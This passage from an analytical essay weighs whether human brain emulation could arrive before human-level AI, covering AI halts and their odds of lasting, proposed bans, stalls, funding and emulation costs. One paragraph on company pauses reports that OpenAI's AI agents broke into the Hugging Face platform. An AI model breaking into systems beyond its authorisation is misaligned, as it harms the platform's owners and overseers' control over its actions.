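A single large project could try to do all the work itself and publish nothing until it had a working human emulation. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible because the work would take many years, staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even a rumour that a method worked would encourage others to look for it. The large staff needed to process the tissue would also make secrecy harder. Laboratories in the field currently publish their maps and software for others to build on.

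Secrecy wouldn't stop the project from using its own discoveries either. The project would have a partial emulation before a whole one, and if the partial one could become a valuable AI, its funders might well prefer to build that. Secrecy also wouldn't slow down companies that don't use brain research. Byrnes thinks that very good secrecy and some luck might let emulation arrive a few years before human-level AI, but only if maps of the human brain were already complete.

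### Is AI already too far ahead?

Brain-derived ideas can help AI only if AI still needs them. Critics of Benson-Tilsen objected that AI companies were making plenty of progress without neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen replied that there would be little reason to build a human emulation unless it could do something important that AI couldn't. If it could, then at some earlier point the project must have put a new ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it.

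The first half of the dilemma looks increasingly likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. Flourish hopes to make its breakthrough by about 2031, slightly later than the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI, so its discovery might come too late to matter even if it met its schedule. A brain-derived method might fix some weaknesses of existing AI, but developers are already working on them by other means.

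The first human-level AI will probably draw little on recent neuroscience, and the argument about partial emulation matters mainly if ordinary AI stalls. Emulation also has its best chance of coming first if AI is slow, and that case accounts for about two thirds of the rough estimate of a little over 4%. If brain research let a brain-inspired AI overtake emulation half the time in that case, the estimate would fall to about 3%. This assumes that forecasts of slow AI don't already allow for help from neuroscience, which some of them may.

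### Coming first and doing harm

Benson-Tilsen's essay is mainly about whether people should do emulation research, and it concludes that by default they shouldn't. Solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be good, because an emulated human might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But solving 5% to 95% of them would be bad, because it would help AI developers without producing an emulation, and a project is much more likely to end up in that range.

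That conclusion needs several premises that the claim about order doesn't: that faster AI progress is harmful, that emulation research speeds AI up noticeably, and that the harm outweighs whatever the research contributes to safety or medicine. Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at human emulation would probably help to create brain-inspired AI first, but still strongly favours mapping the brain, because it could reveal how human drives work while giving AI developers little they don't already have. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the research could bring benefits long before emulation, for example through better brain-computer interfaces, and expresses doubt that neuroscience would lead to more human-like AI.

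The further ahead ordinary AI gets, the more certain it is that emulation will come second, but the less difference emulation research can make to AI. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 therefore has little reason to fear that a better model of a synapse will bring it closer. Benson-Tilsen thinks general AI is more likely than not to be more than 20 years away, though he remarks that nobody else agrees. Brain research could make a large difference to AI in that much time, so the case that it does harm rests partly on a forecast that few people share.

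## What could still put emulation first?

Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stay below human level for about twenty more years while brain research continued, or something would have to bring emulation forward by a decade or more. Most possible scenarios need some of both.

### A halt to advanced AI

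Emulation could come first if governments stopped companies from building more capable AI but left neuroscience alone. A war or a depression would not stop only AI research. The government ban would have to start before anyone built human-level AI and last, in every country able to build it, until an emulation worked.

Suppose a halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. It survives *t* months with probability e^(−*ht*):

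| The halt lasts at least | If *h* is 2% | If *h* is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 96% |
| 5 years | 30% | 84% |
| 20 years | 0.8% | 49% |

If a halt has a 2% risk of ending each month, it is very unlikely to last 20 years. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about 0.3% a month, or 3.5% a year.

Nobody knows how fragile a halt would be, and this uncertainty raises the odds of a very long one. If the two rates are equally likely, a halt has about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years. The average of the two rates, 1.15%, would give only a 6% chance. The results differ because a halt that has already lasted ten years is probably one of the less fragile ones.

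AI companies' pauses have so far lasted days or weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. Its later statement *Managing frontier AI risk* dates a second pause to September 20 through October 1. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports one of the safeguards that followed.

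The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or about 0.3% of 20 years. They show that a leading company will stop when it is worried enough. But OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, and neither pause applied to its competitors.

No US law yet imposes anything longer. The most drastic proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Only the permanent ban could hold AI back for decades, because the pause would end once the rules were written.

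Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January, but President Trump could still veto it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three other proposals, none of them law, and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It has one Republican backer and would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of 2027, they would start in July 2028. The Metaculus forecast puts the chance that general AI will exist by then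 at more than one in four.

Hashim and colleagues also point to a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The next president takes office in January 2029.

A halt in one country wouldn't be enough either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an example of what governments could sign. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The agreement would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, which could in principle take decades. Some of the industry is also more open to the idea than it used to be. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. But the United States and China are still far from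 enforcing a treaty like this.

### Would a halt cover emulation too?

A halt to AI development would help emulation come first only if it didn't also cover emulation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include AI systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A working human emulation would match human performance by definition, so the bill could cover it too.

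News reports three weeks later described the bill as banning systems that *exceed* human cognition. That might allow an emulation of an ordinary person, though perhaps not one running at five times human speed. But Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban AI with certain warning signs of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive humans, which any emulated person would have. A lawyer could argue that a copied brain isn't an artificial intelligence system at all, and a court would have to decide.

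The agreement from the MIRI Technical Governance Team would probably affect emulation less, because it mainly limits the scale of AI training and restricts certain AI research, and slicing and scanning a brain is neither. But an emulation team might use large training runs to fill in missing values, and research on how synapses learn could count as AI research if it would make AI more capable.

For emulation to come first, a halt on AI would also have to cover brain-inspired AI. Otherwise, companies could use what neuroscientists discovered to build a human-level AI long before anyone finished an emulation. That means banning AI that uses some of the brain's methods while permitting emulations, which copy all of them. Legislators might want such a rule if they trusted emulated people more than AI. But many of their reasons for fearing AI, such as how easily it can copy itself, would apply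 to emulations too.

### A long stall in AI

AI progress could also stall below human level even if no one bans it. For emulation to come first, the stall would have to start within a few years and last into the late 2040s.

A financial crash is the easiest way to imagine AI progress stalling. If investors lost patience and the large technology companies cut their spending, training runs would stop growing. But the existing chips would still work, and the 2026 memo that compared the two technologies' timelines estimates that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of this year. After a crash, the owners would rent these chips out for less than they do now, so researchers could test many ideas cheaply. Earlier slumps in AI funding, in the 1970s and around 1990, each lasted less than a decade by the usual dating, and this one would have to last at least twice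 as long for emulation to come first.

Cheap chips would help emulation too, since one emulation would need only about 0.05% of that stock. But a crash would also hurt brain research, because Google builds some of the best software for tracing neurons and money made in technology funds much of the new work on the brain. Losing that support would delay emulation as well.

The lack of a key idea could hold AI back for longer than a lack of funding. Current models still can't build up skill on the job as people do, and no amount of money guarantees a solution. But for emulation to benefit, thousands of researchers, helped by increasingly capable AI, would have to fail for twenty years. Neuroscience would also have to fail to supply the idea, because AI developers could use it without copying the rest of the brain. A stall would therefore favor emulation most if human-level intelligence depends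 on many features of the brain working together, so that discovering any one of them is of little use without the others.

This could be true, and benchmark scores can't rule it out. But it would be surprising, given how many kinds of mental work AI already does without those features.

### Emulation with AI's budget

A government or a group of billionaires might fund emulation as generously as companies fund AI. Money would greatly speed up the parts of the work that laboratories could do in parallel. The table combines the memo's estimates with the obstacles that Schons and others describe.

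| Task | What money can buy | What money can't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a human brain | 16,000 fast microscopes to finish in a year, or 64,000 to finish in three months | Several weeks of chemistry |
| Learning how synapses change | A million laboratory measurements for about $100 million, or 100 million for $5–10 billion | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Recording living brains | More animals, microscopes and laboratories | The scattering of light in deep tissue |
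| Hiring | Higher salaries and more training places | Years of hands-on practice |
| Checking that an emulation learns properly | More emulations and more tests | Weeks or months of simulated life, at up to about five times normal speed |

The 16,000 microscopes needed don't exist yet. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind each year, so making that many would take decades at the present rate. But the instruments are fairly simple, and the memo estimates that the components would cost $0.8–1.6 billion, so a sufficiently motivated company could build a factory to make them.

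The slow part is finding out what to measure, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. If a round of experiments takes four months, from growing the neurons to analysing the results, and researchers need 20 rounds to work out how synapses change, they will need almost seven years, however many laboratories they have. According to Schons, the team that recorded and scanned a young zebrafish needed hundreds of attempts, and each new species often requires its own breakthrough in method. A mouse project would therefore have problems that a fish project couldn't reveal, and a human project would probably have more.

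Extra money would also make less difference to the date than it might seem, because the late-2040s estimate already assumes a budget of tens of billions of dollars. Emulation research now gets perhaps a thousandth of that each year, so a crash programme would mostly make that optimistic schedule believable. To arrive before human-level AI in the 2030s, emulation would have to be ready a decade or more ahead of that schedule.

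It is also hard to see who would pay for a crash programme in brain emulation. A sponsor who wanted useful machines would get them sooner by buying AI. The case for such a programme would be strongest if governments had halted AI and badly wanted an alternative, but then emulation would come first mainly because of the halt.

Schons proposes a much cheaper first step, which is to record and scan the whole brains of many insects or young fish and combine the results, for about $100 million. This wouldn't put emulation first, but it would give a much better idea of how much biological detail an emulation needs, the largest unknown in any plan to copy a human brain.

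### Much less detail than feared

Emulation may need less detail than modellers fear. Shiu's fly model used identical, very simple neurons and tuned a single value, yet it predicted which cells control feeding. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so the brain's fast signalling seems to tolerate a lot of damage. An emulation might likewise tolerate the errors that come from using crude model neurons.

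If simple neurons were enough, researchers could skip most of the molecular labelling. By the memo's estimates, technicians would spend about an hour and a half on each cubic millimetre instead of two and a half, and microscopes would scan the tissue once instead of three or four times, saving 32,000 to 48,000 microscope-years. Researchers would still need the one scan, which would take about 16,000 microscope-years, because even the simplest neurons have to connect to the right neighbours.

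Learning seems to tolerate much less error, as the effect of sedatives on memory suggests. Some common antidepressants also change how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation that got such chemistry slightly wrong might talk sensibly on its first day but become confused or unstable later.

The detail could also matter more than expected. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might require hundreds of molecular labels. Microscopes can distinguish four to six labels in each pass, so 200 labels would take 33 to 50 passes. That would raise the 16,000 microscope-years to more than half a million.

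A more radical shortcut would be to generate a typical infant's neural network in software and raise it, rather than scan an adult's wiring. This might be possible because genes and early development produce a newborn's brain. At five times human speed, the emulation would reach the age of 20 in four years, for about $1.4 billion in computing at the memo's central price of $40,000 an hour. It would be generic, without any existing person's memories. But the plan depends on accurate rules for how synapses form and change, which are the part neuroscientists understand least. A team that had these rules could also use them in an ordinary AI, which wouldn't need a human infant's wiring.

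### AI that helps and is then held back

A much shorter delay to human-level AI would be enough if AI did most of the brain research first. Suppose AI becomes very good at designing experiments and writing simulation software but remains worse than people at many other jobs, and governments then freeze its capabilities while letting laboratories keep using it. The proposals for a halt could produce something like this. MIRI's draft would let existing uses of AI continue, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials slow the growth of capabilities without switching anything off.

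AI could especially help with the update rules, because researchers might learn some of them from simulations instead of living cells. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated ten seconds of one set of chemical reactions in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, using about 2,400 processor-core hours. The memo estimates that a simulation long and complete enough to show lasting change would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, while a laboratory measurement costs $30–100. Better algorithms could make simulation much cheaper, but they can't make the neurons used in laboratory measurements mature faster.

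The memo puts the time from human-level AI to a human emulation at about a year or more. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment. Even a fragile halt could last that long. A halt with a 2% monthly risk of collapse would have a 79% chance of surviving one year and a 49% chance of surviving three.

But the memo's timeline starts when human-level AI already exists, so an emulation that arrives a year later is still second. Emulation would come first only if "first" meant before AI *far beyond* human ability. Someone who hopes emulated people could help humanity handle superintelligence might reasonably care more about that order, but it is a different question from which technology reaches human level first.

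For emulation to come first in the original sense, AI progress would have to stop just short of human level, but at a point where AI could still solve the remaining problems. That range may be narrow. According to the memo, the hardest remaining problem is working out the rules by which neurons behave and change, and this will take nearly human-level AI. Such an AI could already do a large share of the mental work that people do. Weaker AI would need more time to solve the problems, so progress would have to stall for longer.

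Spending more on brain research now would help only slightly. If an emulation took 12 months to build under a halt with a 2% monthly risk, finishing a month earlier would raise the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save about a third of a month, because a much more capable AI would redo most of the work anyway.

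### Could emulations win back work later?

Even if emulations arrived second, Hanson expected that once they were cheap enough, they would take back much of the mental work humans had recently lost to other software. Emulations could run on the same machines, so the other software would no longer have a hardware advantage.

Whether they could compete depends on how much hardware an emulation needs. The memo assumes a fairly detailed model, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and the brain has 170 trillion synapses. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 200,000 H100s. But most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so software could skip nearly all of those updates by updating each synapse only when a spike reached it. Memory would then be the limit, because the chips would still have to hold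 data on every synapse.

The memo's central case has about two petabytes of this data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need roughly 20,000 of them. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $40,000 an hour.

The emulation could run somewhat faster than a person. Each chip would simulate about 4.3 million neurons and would need about 11 microseconds of arithmetic to simulate a tenth of a millisecond of their activity. At five times human speed, the chip would have 20 microseconds for each of these steps, which leaves some time to exchange spikes with other chips. At ten times human speed it would have only 10, too little even for the arithmetic. An hour of human-equivalent thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the memo's figure of about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

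These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The central case assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain simulation. The cost would roughly double if they couldn't delete any, and would halve if they could delete most of them. Either way, emulations would be too expensive for almost any job.

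Hanson's prediction applies only once emulations are as cheap as a typical worker, so high initial prices don't refute it. If computing costs halved every two years, an emulation would cost no more than a $200-an-hour professional in about 11 to 15 years. But AI would also get cheaper over that period, and emulations would have to compete with it rather than with people.

Hanson's claim about hardware is weaker than it looked when he made it. Emulations and AI could run on the same chips, but the chips suit AI far better. Much of an H100's speed comes from circuits designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which a brain simulation can't use. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run an estimated 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Even if the emulation did the work of five people, the same chips could run at least 250 AI copies for each of those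 people. Such a model can write a 2,000-word report for a few cents, while an emulated writer who took three hours at human speed would cost $120,000.

There would also be very few emulations. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000. If the number of chips grew 2.5-fold each year, it would take almost seven years before they could run a million, and then only if they ran nothing else.

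Distillation, in which developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one, might change this, because the smaller network can be much cheaper to run. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's mental abilities, several hundred times fewer than the memo's detailed emulation needs. If memory didn't become the limit again, eight H100s running at the speed the memo assumes could supply that for about $16 an hour, which would make an emulated professional cheaper than a living one.

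Someone would have to produce the training data first. A few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap to imitate, but a person's beliefs and skills change over years. Running the original emulation for a year at human speed would cost about $350 million, and a year of one life might be far too little data. Making an emulated person live through years of experience just to generate data is also a moral problem.

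Distillation could also produce a network that is no longer an emulation. If developers trained the smaller network only on what the emulated person said and did, it would reproduce the behaviour without the brain's internal rules, which Sandberg and Bostrom define as simulation. Training each part of the network on the activity of the matching brain region might preserve more, but nobody knows how much a developer could simplify the brain before the result was just another AI.

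Emulations might still find work where customers insist on a human, or on one particular human. But most customers who want a human could hire a living one for much less. An emulation would have a clearer advantage if the person it copied had died, or if the law kept AI out of certain jobs but let emulated people do them. These jobs could support a profitable business, but they probably wouldn't make up a large share of the world's mental work.

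### Which scenario is most plausible?

A long stall in AI is the most likely way for emulation to come first. It requires neither cooperation between rival governments nor a law that treats emulation differently from brain-inspired AI. In the earlier worked example, futures with slow AI add about 1.5 percentage points to emulation's chance of coming first, assuming brain-inspired AI overtakes it half the time.

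The next possibility is that governments halt AI development. If there is a 10% chance that they enforce a halt in time, a 25% chance that it lasts 20 years, and a one-in-three chance that it bans brain-inspired AI but permits emulation, then the chance of emulation coming first this way is a little under 1%. The 10% and one-in-three figures are guesses, and political support for a halt has grown quickly in 2026, so the true chance could be several times higher. A shorter halt would also be enough if existing AI helped develop emulation. If "first" only meant before superintelligence, the most plausible scenario would be a halt of a few years when AI is at about human level.

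A low-detail shortcut is less likely to change the order, because it would leave the problems of scanning and learning unsolved. It is still more likely to do so than a crash programme, since the brain may be simpler to copy than anyone knows, while nobody has offered emulation a budget close to AI's. Either could put emulation first if AI were already delayed, but neither looks fast enough to do so otherwise.

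Hanson's scenario is the weakest case for emulation coming first, because it assumes that human-level AI arrives before emulation. Emulations could become economically important later in that scenario, but only if they became much cheaper relative to AI.
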